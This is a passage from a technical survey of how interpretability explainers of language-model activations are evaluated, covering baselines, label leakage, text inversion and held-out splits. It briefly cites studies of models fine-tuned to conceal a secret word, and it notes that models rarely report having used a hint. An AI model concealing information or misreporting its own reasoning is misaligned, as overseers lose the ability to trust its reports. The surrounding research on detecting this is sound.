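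Some scores can be obtained without reading the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The pipeline cuts each excerpt around the feature's peak activation, so the peak is on the middle token in 91.3% of the activating excerpts. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating excerpts) of 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models given the descriptions.

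Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the pipeline's code. The reconstruction matters somewhat, since placing the negative marks at random lowers the rule's accuracy to 0.880. A rule that only counts the marks reaches 0.969 regardless of their positions. The language models may not have exploited the cue, because they rarely followed it in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. Such cues are a bigger risk for trained models. Chen trained a small simulator on the stored excerpts, and the same architecture trained without descriptions reached 83% of that simulator's held-out score.

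### Measuring what the vector adds

Several controls remove the information in the vector and keep everything else, and they produce different baselines.

| Control | What its score measures | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label for every item | Credit for one fixed answer | A broad label that is not the most frequent may earn more |
| Zero vector | Credit for the explainer's default answer | A fine-tuned explainer may respond oddly to an input it never saw |
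| Random vector of the same length | Credit for a fluent answer about a meaningless direction | Random directions may also be unlike anything in training |
| Shuffled vectors, each from another item | Credit for realistic wording and topics | A specific wrong answer can earn less than a vague one |
| Explainer trained without the vector | Credit for all that training can learn from the labels, the question and any text | Requires another training run |

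Researchers can't use a zero vector with the activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues, which divide by the vector's length. They would have to use a random direction or leave out the injection.

Shuffling is cheap and keeps every vector realistic, but it can set the baseline too low. Suppose that a share $p_k$ of labels belongs to topic $k$, and that the judge gives a point for naming the right topic. An explainer that always names the most common topic scores $\max_k p_k$. If a shuffled explainer names topics as often as they occur in the labels, it scores

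$$\sum_k p_k^2 \le \max_k p_k$$

If one topic makes up 20% of the labels and sixteen others make up 5% each, a fixed answer that always names the most common topic scores 20%, and the shuffled explainer scores 8%. A researcher who ran only the shuffled control would attribute to the vector 12 points that the fixed answer could get without it.

Shuffling can also leave some examples with their own vectors. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) studies passing activations from one model to another, but its controls would suit explainers too. Random vectors of the right length produced no correct answers, and vectors from the wrong examples were also destructive. The shuffle only exchanged vectors between prompts of equal length, so 13 of the 396 examples had no partner and kept their own vector. The paper therefore repeated the control on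 the other 383.

Some recent tests of explainers change the subject model or the prompt and keep the question the same. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests an explainer on twelve models, each fine-tuned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The explanations contained the model's own secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. An explainer that just favored the word "moon" would have used it often for every model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses activations from unrelated prompts, such as "What is 15 times 27?", as a control. If the oracle names the hidden word there too, it is guessing from its prior or making things up.

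Judges need their own baseline. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) uses judges written to recognise particular quirks that researchers had trained into models, and applies each judge to models with a different quirk, where any credit it gives is noise. Bauer and colleagues instead score separately whether a description is concrete and specific enough to be proved wrong, which would expose an explainer that relies on safe generalities.

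Chen proposes that papers report a description score next to the best score that any rule achieves on the same items without reading the description. The score counts as evidence about the description only if it is higher than that baseline and shuffling the descriptions removes the advantage. On ordinary text cut at random points, one simulator had a correlation of 0.331 when given the real descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones, while the best rule based on token position scored 0.015. This comparison also works for explainers, with the highest score among the controls that lack the right vector as the baseline.

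If $s$ is the explainer's score, $s_0$ the baseline and $s_{\max}$ the highest possible score, the share of the available improvement that the explainer achieves is

$$\frac{s - s_0}{s_{\max} - s_0}$$

In Li and colleagues' patching results for Qwen3-8B, the score was 64.0% with the vector and 59.9% without it. The vector therefore brought 4.1 of the 40.1 percentage points of improvement that were still possible, or about 10%. For Llama-3.1-8B the figure is about 6%. The gains are small but well outside the reported standard errors.

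The raw scores should appear alongside this ratio because its ceiling may be unrealistic. Neuronpedia's labels, for example, average only 0.43 on the simulator score, so the plain difference from the baseline is more informative there. A nearest-neighbour lookup also uses the vector, so it can beat all of these baselines without learning anything beyond its training labels.

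## Held-out inputs

Holding out inputs is the least demanding split. Only the prompts are new, so an explainer can't pass by memorising its training examples, but it can still use everything it learned about how this subject model usually responds.

Belinda Li and colleagues tested activation patching and input ablation this way. Their results let us estimate how much of a held-out score depends on access to the subject model's internal values.

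### Predicting the result of a patch

The patching prompts come from CounterFact, a collection of facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". Each prompt stops before the answer and lists the permitted ones (France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt or unknown).

As in the earlier example, activations from a matching prompt about Rome replace those at one token position in the Paris prompt. The researchers average the Rome activations over a quarter of the layers (eight in Llama-3.1-8B, nine in Qwen3-8B) and insert the average at every layer of that quarter.

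The explainer receives the Paris prompt, the token, the layers and the averaged vector, but not the Rome prompt, so the vector is its only direct evidence about Rome. It has to generate a sentence stating whether the output would change, for example to Italy, or remain France.

An exact match requires both parts of the answer to be right. The table also gives separate scores for whether the output changes (macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "changed" and "unchanged") and for the answer after the patch. All scores are out of 100, with standard errors below 1.

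| Subject model | Explainer | Exact match | Changed or not | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained without the vector | 59.9 | 76.5 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, no explainer training | 5.0 | 24.4 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 77.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained without the vector | 45.2 | 73.9 | 50.8 |
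| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 75.1 | 47.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, no explainer training | 3.2 | 31.4 | 7.0 |

As earlier sections showed, removing the patched-in vector lowers exact match only slightly. Using a different model as the explainer lowers it more, even with the vector, by 9.9 points when Llama explains Qwen and 6.9 when Qwen explains Llama. A Qwen explainer without the vector therefore predicts Qwen's behaviour better than a Llama explainer with it, and the same is true with the models swapped.

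An explainer could get 60% right without any information about Rome because the output doesn't change in about half of the cases. The correct answer is then whatever the subject model normally says, and an explainer that started as a copy of the subject can often work that out by reading the prompt. In some other cases, the patch is at the position of a listed option, such as "Italy", and the explainer can guess that this option becomes the answer.

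Belinda Li and colleagues interpret the advantage of self-explanation as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can explain its own internals better than another model can. The results show that being the subject model helps, but not that the help comes from reading internal values, since most of the advantage remains without the vector.

Belinda Li and colleagues did not train Llama to explain Qwen without Qwen's vectors, so it's unclear whether the vectors helped. If Llama would have scored about 54 without them, they made no difference. When Llama is the subject, Qwen with the vector is slightly better than Llama without it at predicting whether the output changes (75.1 against 73.9) but worse at predicting the answer (47.6 against 50.8). Perhaps the vector helps an explainer predict whether a patch changes the output, and similarity to the subject helps it predict the answer.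 The first difference is small enough to be noise, though.

### What balancing the labels left behind

After Belinda Li and colleagues balanced the labels, the test set for Llama-3.1-8B had 2,843 patches that changed the output and 2,757 that did not, so an explainer that always gives the same answer would be right about half the time.

However, the balance disappears within particular kinds of patch, including the earlier example of the original answer's token. The table gives the more common outcome in the training data for each type of token and each quarter of the layers.

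| Patched token | Layers 0–7 | Layers 8–15 | Layers 16–23 | Layers 24–31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the subject ("Paris") | Changed | Changed | Changed | Unchanged |
| Relation ("is the capital of") | Changed | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Option for the original answer | Changed | Changed | Changed | Unchanged |
| Any other option | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed | Changed |

A rule that looks up these 16 entries is right on 4,175 of the 5,600 test patches, or about 75%. Its macro F1 is 74.1, compared with 73.9 for the explainer trained without the vector and 77.5 for the full explainer. So when predicting whether the output changes, an explainer could score within about 3 points of the full explainer while reading nothing in the prompt except the type of token patched.

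The rule does better than the explainer if it also distinguishes the option that answers the second prompt ("Italy") from the remaining options. Patches at that option changed the output every time, while patches at the remaining options usually didn't. With this distinction, the rule is right on 82% of the test patches and has a macro F1 of about 82. An explainer could get the same information from the vector, because the vector comes from the second prompt. It would then only need to recognise Rome in the vector and look up the usual outcome.

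An explainer that learned the 16 entries learned something true about where Llama represents information about the answer. The entries are consistent with this information moving from the subject of the sentence to the options over successive layers. But the explainer learned an average over thousands of prompts, so it would give the same answer for an unusual prompt in which the information moved differently. The test has too few such prompts, or at least doesn't score them separately.

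A further experiment shows that explainers can read information from the vector. Qwen's exact match was 64.0 with the original question, and it barely changed when the question left out the layer numbers (65.0) or the token (63.9). Belinda Li and colleagues suspected that the explainer could recover these details from the vector and the prompt. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to name the token and the layers from only those two inputs, and it was exactly right 98.7% of the time.

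This result also limits what we can conclude from the 4.1-point drop. When two inputs carry the same information, an explainer retrained without one of them can use the other, so the drop measures only what the vector adds to the rest of the question. The full explainer may rely on the vector much more than the drop suggests. To test this, researchers would have to give the full explainer a wrong vector without retraining it, much as Tang and colleagues replaced a neuron's value while their model was running.

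### Predicting the effect of a hint

In the input-ablation task, the explainer reads a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a hint that names one of the four options at random. Without receiving a vector, it predicts how the subject model's answer would change if the hint were removed.

Belinda Li and colleagues worded the hint to get a reasonable number of both outcomes. The hint was "The answer is B" for Qwen and "The answer to the previous, unrelated question was B" for instruction-tuned Llama.

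| Subject model | Explainer | Exact match | Changed or not | Answer without the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 71.3 | 67.8 |

Training matters. Before training, removing the hint changed Qwen's answer in 67% of cases, but Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6%, and its exact-match score was 8.9. This fits earlier findings that models rarely report having used a hint.

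But the correct response depends only on the subject's answers with and without the hint. An explainer that can predict both will get full marks without knowing anything about how the subject computes them. A copy of the subject model is well placed to predict these answers, which probably explains why self-explanation has a much larger advantage here (25 points for Qwen) than in patching.

For Qwen, the crude rule that the model always follows the hint accounts for nearly all of the score. A random hint should differ from Qwen's own answer 75% of the time, and Qwen's answer changed in 67% of cases, so it seems to have followed about nine in ten of the hints that differed. An explainer that assumes Qwen always follows the hint would therefore predict the right outcome in about 92% of cases: the 67% where the answer changes and the 25% where the hint agrees with Qwen's own answer. If the explainer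 also knows Qwen's own answer 90.6% of the time, it should get both parts right in about $0.92 \times 0.906$, or 83%, of cases, which is close to the reported 83.4.

The same rule doesn't work for Llama, which seems to have followed the hint only about half the time. The best fixed guess is that the answer never changes, which is right in 63% of cases. Combined with a 75.3% chance of correctly predicting Llama's own answer, that would give an exact match of about 47, well below the Llama explainer's 63.8. The explainer must have learned something about when Llama follows hints, but we can't tell from new questions whether it did so by working out both answers from the text or in some other way.

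### Recovering the prompt from the activations

The explainers above could see the prompt, but many others receive only activations. Millicent Li and colleagues, a different group, tested whether these explainers can still answer from the prompt's text.

One study tested Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains a language model to answer questions about the activations of all tokens at one layer, and Patchscopes, which inserts a single activation into a model without training it for the task. Both had to answer six kinds of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens.

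Their baseline is the same language model, given the original prompt and the question but no activations. In a further test, they trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15, then had an ordinary language model answer the question from the reconstruction. The figures below are averages over the six kinds of question.

| What answers the question | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ministral-8B-Instruct |
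|---|---|---|
| LIT, from all activations at a layer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, from one activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Untrained model, from the original prompt | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Untrained model, from the reconstructed prompt | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The reconstruction was nearly perfect, with a BLEU score (a measure of overlap in wording) of about 95 out of 100, which is why the last two rows are the same. The text can contain all the information an explainer needs to answer these questions.

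The averages hide some differences between tasks. With Llama, LIT was better than the text baseline at naming an athlete's sport (0.84 against 0.76) and position (0.66 against 0.59), but worse at naming the country a food comes from. Its lead on athletes may come from shorter answers rather than information from the activations. Millicent Li and colleagues point out that the 20-token limit penalises untrained models, which tend to be wordy, while LIT has learned to answer briefly.

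Text inversion is harder from a single activation. The best reconstructions had a BLEU score of 13 and usually kept the topic and sentence structure but not the names. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Even so, answers based on these reconstructions averaged 0.31 for Llama, not far below Patchscopes at 0.38. Patchscopes had an easier test, because its answer counted as correct if inserting the activation at any layer produced the right word. When the activation could be inserted at only one layer, its average fell to about 0.10.

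These results show that an explainer that reconstructs the prompt before answering would score about as well as LIT, but they don't prove that LIT works this way. Testing on new prompts doesn't change this, because an explainer that has learned to invert activations can invert new ones too. The reconstruction model had never trained on these factual questions.

Karvonen and colleagues took the problem into account when they trained their activation oracles. In their classification data, two-thirds of the examples use a single activation, because an oracle given the whole sequence can solve many of the tasks by text inversion. This makes text inversion less useful during training but doesn't rule it out, since a question such as whether a headline is about Donald Trump is still a question about the text.

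### Facts that are not in the prompt

A test rules out text inversion only if the answer is something that the subject model has learned and the prompt doesn't contain. Millicent Li and colleagues built PersonaQA for this purpose. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game, and fine-tuned the subject model on 500 biographies and interviews per person. The test prompt is only "My name is" followed by the name. Even an explainer that recovers this text perfectly can't get the person's favourite food from it.

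The explainer can guess a person's attributes from the name, though, so the dataset has three versions. In the original version, the attributes suit the names, so "Mohammad Aziz" comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The shuffled version reassigns the attributes, so he comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, all names and attributes are made up, such as "Gravos Brixuna", who plays "Zephyrball".

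| Version | Untrained model, from the name alone | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These are averages over the six attributes for Llama. The drop is largest for countries, where LIT's accuracy fell from 0.72 on the original version to 0.03 on the shuffled one. Patchscopes did best on the shuffled version, but nearly all of its score comes from sports, board games and music, where there are few common answers and it gets many attempts.

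When the explainers received activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, their answers matched the original attributes more often than the shuffled ones. They were describing attributes a language model would associate with the name Mohammad Aziz, even though the subject model had learned different ones. Averages over ordinary questions can't reveal this, because the explainer and the subject model have usually learned the same facts.

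Millicent Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, fine-tuning the explainer's underlying model on a larger set of fantasy people and giving it activations from a subject model that had not been trained on them. A faithful explainer should have had no facts about these people to report. LIT still averaged 0.27, compared with 0.24 when the subject model had been trained on the facts. The 0.27 did not come from the subject model's knowledge. Guessing could account for a good part of both scores, because each attribute had at most ten possible values in this version.

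The zeros on the fantasy version are harder to interpret. The subject model could complete most of the facts when prompted with a phrase such as "Gravos Brixuna likes to", so the knowledge was in its weights, but it may not have been in its activations while the model read "My name is Gravos Brixuna". A model may not retrieve someone's favourite board game until the text requires it. In that case even a perfect explainer would fail, so success on PersonaQA is more informative than failure. On the larger fantasy set, even a linear probe (a simple classifier trained directly on the activations) got only about 25% of the answers about new people right.

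### The rebuilt test

Karvonen and colleagues report some success. The original dataset wasn't public, so they built their own with guidance from the original's creators, using only the shuffled design, with 500 texts about each of 100 people. They fine-tuned a copy of each subject model on these texts, gave an activation oracle all the activations from "My name is" plus the name, and asked open questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" The oracle had trained only on activations from the model before this fine-tuning.

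On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with no oracle training to about 14% with the full training data. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%, but the choice of training data made no clear difference. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this may be because Claude stored the facts differently or because they trained its oracle differently.

Text inversion alone can't explain these results, because the prompt contains only a name and the names no longer predict the attributes. Guessing is a more plausible explanation. Many attribute values belonged to just three to five of the 100 people, so always naming one such value would be right 3% to 5% of the time. Fixed guesses about sports or music might score higher. The untrained oracle's 5% is also a weak baseline, because its score may be low partly because it didn't answer in a usable form. A better baseline would be the trained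 oracle's score on the same names with activations from the subject model before fine-tuning. If that score were well below 14%, the difference would have to come from what the subject model learned in fine-tuning.

The 14% is hard to judge because, as Karvonen and colleagues say, it is unclear how well a perfect explainer could do. Their dataset has too few examples of each attribute to train a linear probe. They cite a related dataset on which Millicent Li and colleagues' probe achieved 25%. The 14% would look better if 25% were the ceiling, but the two datasets differ in their people, attributes and number of possible answers.

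The subject models' own knowledge was also brittle. They answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where chance is 50%. Karvonen and colleagues think the activations may not represent the facts robustly. The oracles for Llama and Qwen did better on the yes-or-no questions than the fine-tuned models themselves. This may mean that the oracles could extract information the models failed to use, or only that the fine-tuned models had become bad at that format.

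### Shortcuts that survive new prompts

Exact memorisation is the only shortcut that new prompts reliably remove. A looser form of lookup still works, because the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts. An explainer that has seen many patches on capital cities can reuse those results for a country it hasn't seen. It can also still rely on the label prior, as the 16-entry rule does, or on general knowledge of models, such as the assumption that Qwen follows hints. Text inversion works on any new prompt that contains the answer. PersonaQA blocks text inversion by keeping the facts out of the prompt, and would do so even if the explainer had seen the prompts before.

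New prompts also don't reveal errors or conventions in the training method. Few patching labels are simply wrong, but they describe one particular experiment. Belinda Li and colleagues ask their explainer what would happen if a vector were "added" at certain tokens, or if someone steered the model towards it, but their labels come from replacing the activations with an average over eight or nine layers. Adding the vector at those layers could well have a different effect. An explainer trained on these labels learns to give the result of the replacement, and that answer is scored as correct on every held-out prompt.

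## Held-out features

Unlike testing on new prompts, testing on SAE features rules out text inversion, because a feature's direction has no source text. In the most common version, researchers set aside a random sample of one SAE's dictionary (its full set of features) and train the explainer on the labels of the rest. The test answers come from the same labelling pipeline as the training labels.

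### The standard split

Belinda Li and colleagues tested their explainers this way on Llama-3.1-8B. They set aside 50 features from each of the 31 layers with Neuronpedia labels (all but layer 3), or 1,550 in total. They mention no rule for choosing them, so the choice was presumably random. The main explainer was another copy of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the remaining labels.

| Source of the description | Judge score | Simulator score |
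|---|---|---|
| Trained explainer | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Label of the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| Neuronpedia's label for the feature | 100 | 43.3 |

The untrained baseline, an existing method called SelfIE, otherwise works like the adapters of Pepper and colleagues. Its answer depends on the strength of the inserted vector, so Li and colleagues tried five strengths and kept the best answer.

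They repeated part of the experiment on Gemma-2-9B, using only the judge. The scores were lower but in the same order: 43.5 for Gemma explaining itself, 32.4 for the nearest label and 24.1 for the untrained model. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma scored higher as an explainer, at 57.1.

### What beating the nearest neighbour rules out

The trained explainer's lead of 17.7 points over the lookup on the judge score shows that it does more than repeat the closest label it has seen. On the simulator score, the lookup is a weak baseline, since the untrained model beats it without having seen any labels. The trained explainer's lead of 8.7 points over the untrained model is the more informative comparison there. The lookup probably does better on the judge score because its answers are real Neuronpedia labels, with the usual wording and level of detail.

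Neither baseline covers an explainer that combines many neighbours. A simple version would let every training feature vote for its own label, with closer features getting more weight:

$$p(E \mid v) = \sum_i w_i(v)\,\mathbf{1}[E_i = E], \qquad w_i(v) = \frac{e^{\langle v_i, v\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\langle v_j, v\rangle/\tau}}$$

Here $E_i$ is the label of training feature $v_i$, and $\mathbf{1}[E_i = E]$ is 1 if that label is $E$ and 0 otherwise. The parameter $\tau$ controls how much distant features count. When $\tau$ is very small, only the nearest feature counts and the formula reduces to the lookup. A language model can also combine labels, so that neighbours labelled "city names" and "seats of government" produce "capital cities", a label that may not appear in the training set.

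Voting among neighbours can be much more accurate than the lookup. Suppose a new feature and its five nearest neighbours all respond to the same thing, and the labelling method gets each one right 70% of the time, independently. The nearest neighbour's label and the new feature's own label are then each right 70% of the time, while a majority vote of the five neighbours is right 84% of the time. Averaging over neighbours could therefore also produce the small lead that Li and colleagues' explainer has over Neuronpedia's labels on the simulator score.

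Li and colleagues report only baselines that look up a single neighbour. A fairer baseline would give a language model the labels of the 10 or 50 nearest training features and ask it for one description.

If similar directions do similar things in the subject model, an accurate explainer will describe them similarly, whether it has learned the mechanism or only interpolates. Only neighbouring directions that behave differently can distinguish the two possibilities. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes such a case in Pythia-160M, a small language model. One feature is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. At least one of the features was active on 366 tokens, but both were active on only seven.

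Adding either feature's direction to the model's activations nevertheless made the same target token more likely in most of the 18 prompts tested. An SAE's encoder determines when a feature is active, and the decoder direction is what the feature then adds to the activation. An explainer given only the decoder direction could correctly report the shared effect and still lose points on both features, because the labels describe the inputs that activate the features.

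### How random splits leak

Li and colleagues held out 50 of about 131,000 features per layer. If a test feature has a near-duplicate in the same layer, the duplicate has a 99.96% chance of being available for training.

It's less clear how many features have duplicates. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggests counting the features whose cosine similarity to their nearest neighbour exceeds a chosen threshold, so the count depends on that threshold. According to *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), nearest neighbours are much closer than random directions, but few features have an extremely close one. In one SAE, all the extremely close neighbours that the researchers examined were dead, meaning never active in 250 million tokens. A labelling method has no excerpts to describe for a dead feature, so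 a dead duplicate is unlikely to leak a useful label. Very close pairs were more common in Inception-v1, an image model.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* uses a looser threshold of 0.7 and covers more than 600 SAEs. It ranks features by their average share of the total activation. In the median SAE, the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates per feature as active features in general, so leakage may be worst for the features that contribute most to how the SAE represents an activation. The paper also finds that labels become more alike as directions get closer, but the rank correlation is only 0.42, so a neighbour's label helps predict a feature's own label but not reliably.

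Features also have copies at other layers, because a direction can persist in the residual stream. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites work by Balagansky and colleagues that found most residual-stream features relatively unchanged across layers. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) describes a feature at layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B that has close counterparts in adjacent layers, though the similarity tends to decrease in layers farther away.

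Li and colleagues' lookup results fit this. For Llama, searching the training features of all layers worked better than searching only the test feature's own layer. For Gemma, the two searches scored about the same (32.4 and 33.1). Counts based on direction may also miss some copies. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) warns that the organisation of the residual stream may change over several layers, so features with the same meaning may not keep the same direction.

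Shared labels can also cause leakage, even between features whose directions differ. Pepper and colleagues held out about a tenth of the Goodfire features. The event-listener feature's generic label applies to 51 features, and a random split of that size leaves about 46 of them in the training set on average. An explainer can then learn the test label word for word during training and only has to recognise roughly which kind of vector it goes with.

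Leakage raises an explainer's score, but it can shrink the explainer's lead over the lookup. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of Li and colleagues' test features had near-duplicates with almost the same label, and that both the explainer and the lookup scored 95 on them. To match the published averages, the explainer would have to score about 68 on the other features and the lookup about 43. Removing the duplicates would therefore lower the explainer's score by about eight points but increase its lead from 18 points to 25. This makes the lead better evidence than the score, at least against copying from a single neighbour.

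### Training on fewer features

When the training set is small, few test features have near-duplicates in it. Li and colleagues trained on 0.8% of the features, so a test feature with ten near-copies in the dictionaries would have had about a 7.5% chance of having at least one of them in the training set.

Converted from percentages of the final scores to points, the results are approximately:

| Source of the description | Training features | Judge score | Simulator score |
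|---|---|---|---|
| Trained explainer | 0.8% | 54 | 36 |
| Trained explainer | All | 76 | 45 |
| Nearest label | 0.8% | 32 | 19 |
| Nearest label | All | 59 | 34 |
| Untrained model, best of five | None | 40 | 36 |

When trained on 0.8% of the data, the explainer gets nearly the same judge score as a lookup that uses all of it, and a slightly higher simulator score. Li and colleagues therefore describe self-explanation as about a hundred times more data-efficient. This result is better evidence against copying than the final score, because few of the explainer's answers here can come from near-duplicates.

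The comparison with the untrained model is less favourable. After training on the first 1,024 labels per layer, the explainer only matched the untrained model's best of five attempts on the simulator score. Its judge score rose by 14 points, but some of that gain may come from learning how Neuronpedia words its labels. Taking the best of five attempts raises the untrained model's score, so the comparison may understate how much training helped.

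Nearly all of the explainer's lead over the untrained model on the simulator score appeared as the training set grew from 0.8% to 100% of its full size. Nearly all of the test features' near-duplicates also entered the training set over that range, so the curve can't show whether the additional labels taught the explainer finer distinctions or gave it closer neighbours to copy.

### Splits by cluster, topic and dictionary

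After choosing the test features, researchers could filter near-duplicates out of the full training set by dropping every training feature, at any layer, whose cosine similarity to a test feature exceeds some threshold. With 1,550 test features and about four million others, this should remove little of the training data. They could also assign whole clusters of similar directions to one side of the split, but long chains of neighbours can join most of a dictionary into one cluster.

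Testing at several thresholds would be more informative than testing at one. If the explainer's score falls steeply as the nearest permitted neighbour gets further away, the explainer depends on neighbours. A slow decline would suggest that it uses more general information in the direction. Neither Li and colleagues nor Pepper and colleagues report such a test.

The result depends on how researchers measure similarity. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that comparing decoder directions doesn't test whether two features are active on the same tokens. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) adds that directions, activation patterns, effects on the output and written explanations can give different answers. A careful split would at least remove training features that are active on the same texts as a test feature or have a similar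 direction.

A split by topic keeps a whole subject, such as chemistry or music, out of training. It tests whether an explainer can describe content that is absent from its training labels. Pepper and colleagues hold out individual Wikipedia topics, which is a milder test, since holding out one composer leaves many others in the training set. Researchers should sort the features by the texts that activate them, because sorting by label would put mislabelled features in the wrong groups. The event-listener feature, for example, might end up in a group about the assistant's behaviour.

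A split by dictionary trains the explainer on features from one SAE and tests it on features from another. If both SAEs come from the same layer of the same model, many of the test features may be copies of training features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares two SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 and 1,536 features, and finds that 657 features of the larger one, about 43%, have no close match in the smaller. The other 57% would be poor test items for an explainer trained on the smaller SAE.

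The overlap varies with how researchers train the SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares SAEs for Pythia-160M that differ only in their random starting values. Their features match less well on average when the dictionaries are larger, and better after longer training. A second paper titled *Position* (2025), on the consistency of SAE features, matched the features of two separately trained SAEs and compared their independently written explanations. Matched features with closer directions had more similar explanations. A feature's label can therefore leak through its match in another dictionary, even when the two features were labelled in separate runs.

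| Test items | What a high score would add | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Features with no close neighbour in training | The explainer isn't copying near-duplicates | Interpolation between distant neighbours, label style |
| Features on an unseen topic | It can describe content missing from its training labels | Label style, and copying from similar topics |
| Unmatched features of another dictionary | Its skill isn't specific to one SAE | Errors that both sets of labels share |
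| Another kind of vector | Its skill isn't specific to SAE features | Text inversion, if the vectors come from texts |

If the training method also labels the new test features, its systematic errors remain in the answer key in all of these splits.

### Adapters that memorise

Pepper and colleagues' adapters suggest that training more parameters leads to more memorisation. Their full-rank adapter had a loss on SAE labels of 0.64 in training and 1.743 on held-out features, which means it typically gave each correct token a probability of about 53% in training and 17% on held-out features. Their scalar affine adapter, which has fewer trained parameters, had essentially no gap between training and held-out loss.

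The gap between training and held-out loss reveals that the full-rank adapter memorised. A researcher who looked only at held-out loss would have preferred that adapter, because its loss on new features was slightly lower than the scalar adapter's (1.743 against 1.787). Stopping early didn't solve the problem. After one pass through the data, the full-rank adapter was already worse than the best combined adapter (scalar plus low-rank), with a loss of 1.69 against 1.66.

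The same full-rank design didn't overfit on Wikipedia topics. Pepper and colleagues attribute this to the topic vectors varying in fewer dimensions. About 200 dimensions contain more than 90% of their variance, while SAE directions span nearly all 4,096. If the inputs vary in only 200 dimensions, about $4{,}096 \times 200$, or 0.8 million, of the 16.8 million entries in the adapter's matrix $W$ have any practical effect.

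They also tested whether the number of labels was responsible, since each topic has about 17 labels and each SAE feature has only one. With a single label per topic, the loss on held-out topics still fell throughout training. With six labels per SAE feature, the full-rank adapter still overfitted, and its held-out loss began to rise about a third of the way through the first pass.

The scalar adapter partly makes up for the weakness of a random split because it treats every direction alike, so it can't store a separate answer for each region of the activation space. When it describes an unseen feature correctly, the frozen language model must be getting the specific content from the vector. This argument doesn't apply to Li and colleagues' explainers, which have far more trainable parameters.

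### Transfer between kinds of vector

Pepper and colleagues trained adapters on three sets of vectors for Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on all three. One set comes from Llama Scope, the collection of SAEs that Li and colleagues also used. The Goodfire set comes from a separate SAE for the instruction-tuned model. The Wikipedia set contains differences between activations, not SAE features.

The table's SAE columns show the hit rate in generation scoring, and its last column shows recall@1 on topics. All values are percentages.

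| Training vectors | Adapter | Llama Scope | Goodfire | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Scalar | 46.1 | 52.1 | 8.7 |
| Llama Scope | Scalar plus low-rank | 44.6 | 42.1 | 0.8 |
| Goodfire | Scalar | 47.6 | 59.2 | 8.4 |
| Goodfire | Scalar plus low-rank | 43.6 | 55.2 | 2.8 |
| Wikipedia | Scalar | 39.3 | 47.0 | 79.4 |
| Wikipedia | Full-rank | 22.1 | 32.0 | 93.7 |
| None | Untrained | 30.1 | 36.4 | 1.3 |

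Each method had six attempts per vector, so the full-rank adapter's result on topics is higher than the 82.9% it achieved with one attempt. The SAE hit rates come from rescoring the best attempt, as in the experiment with capitals.

The full-rank adapter was best on its own topics but transferred badly. Its hit rate on Llama Scope features was 22.1%, compared with 30.1% for the untrained method and 39.3% for the scalar adapter trained on the same topics. A test restricted to held-out topics would have ranked the full-rank adapter above the scalar one, which works better on these features.

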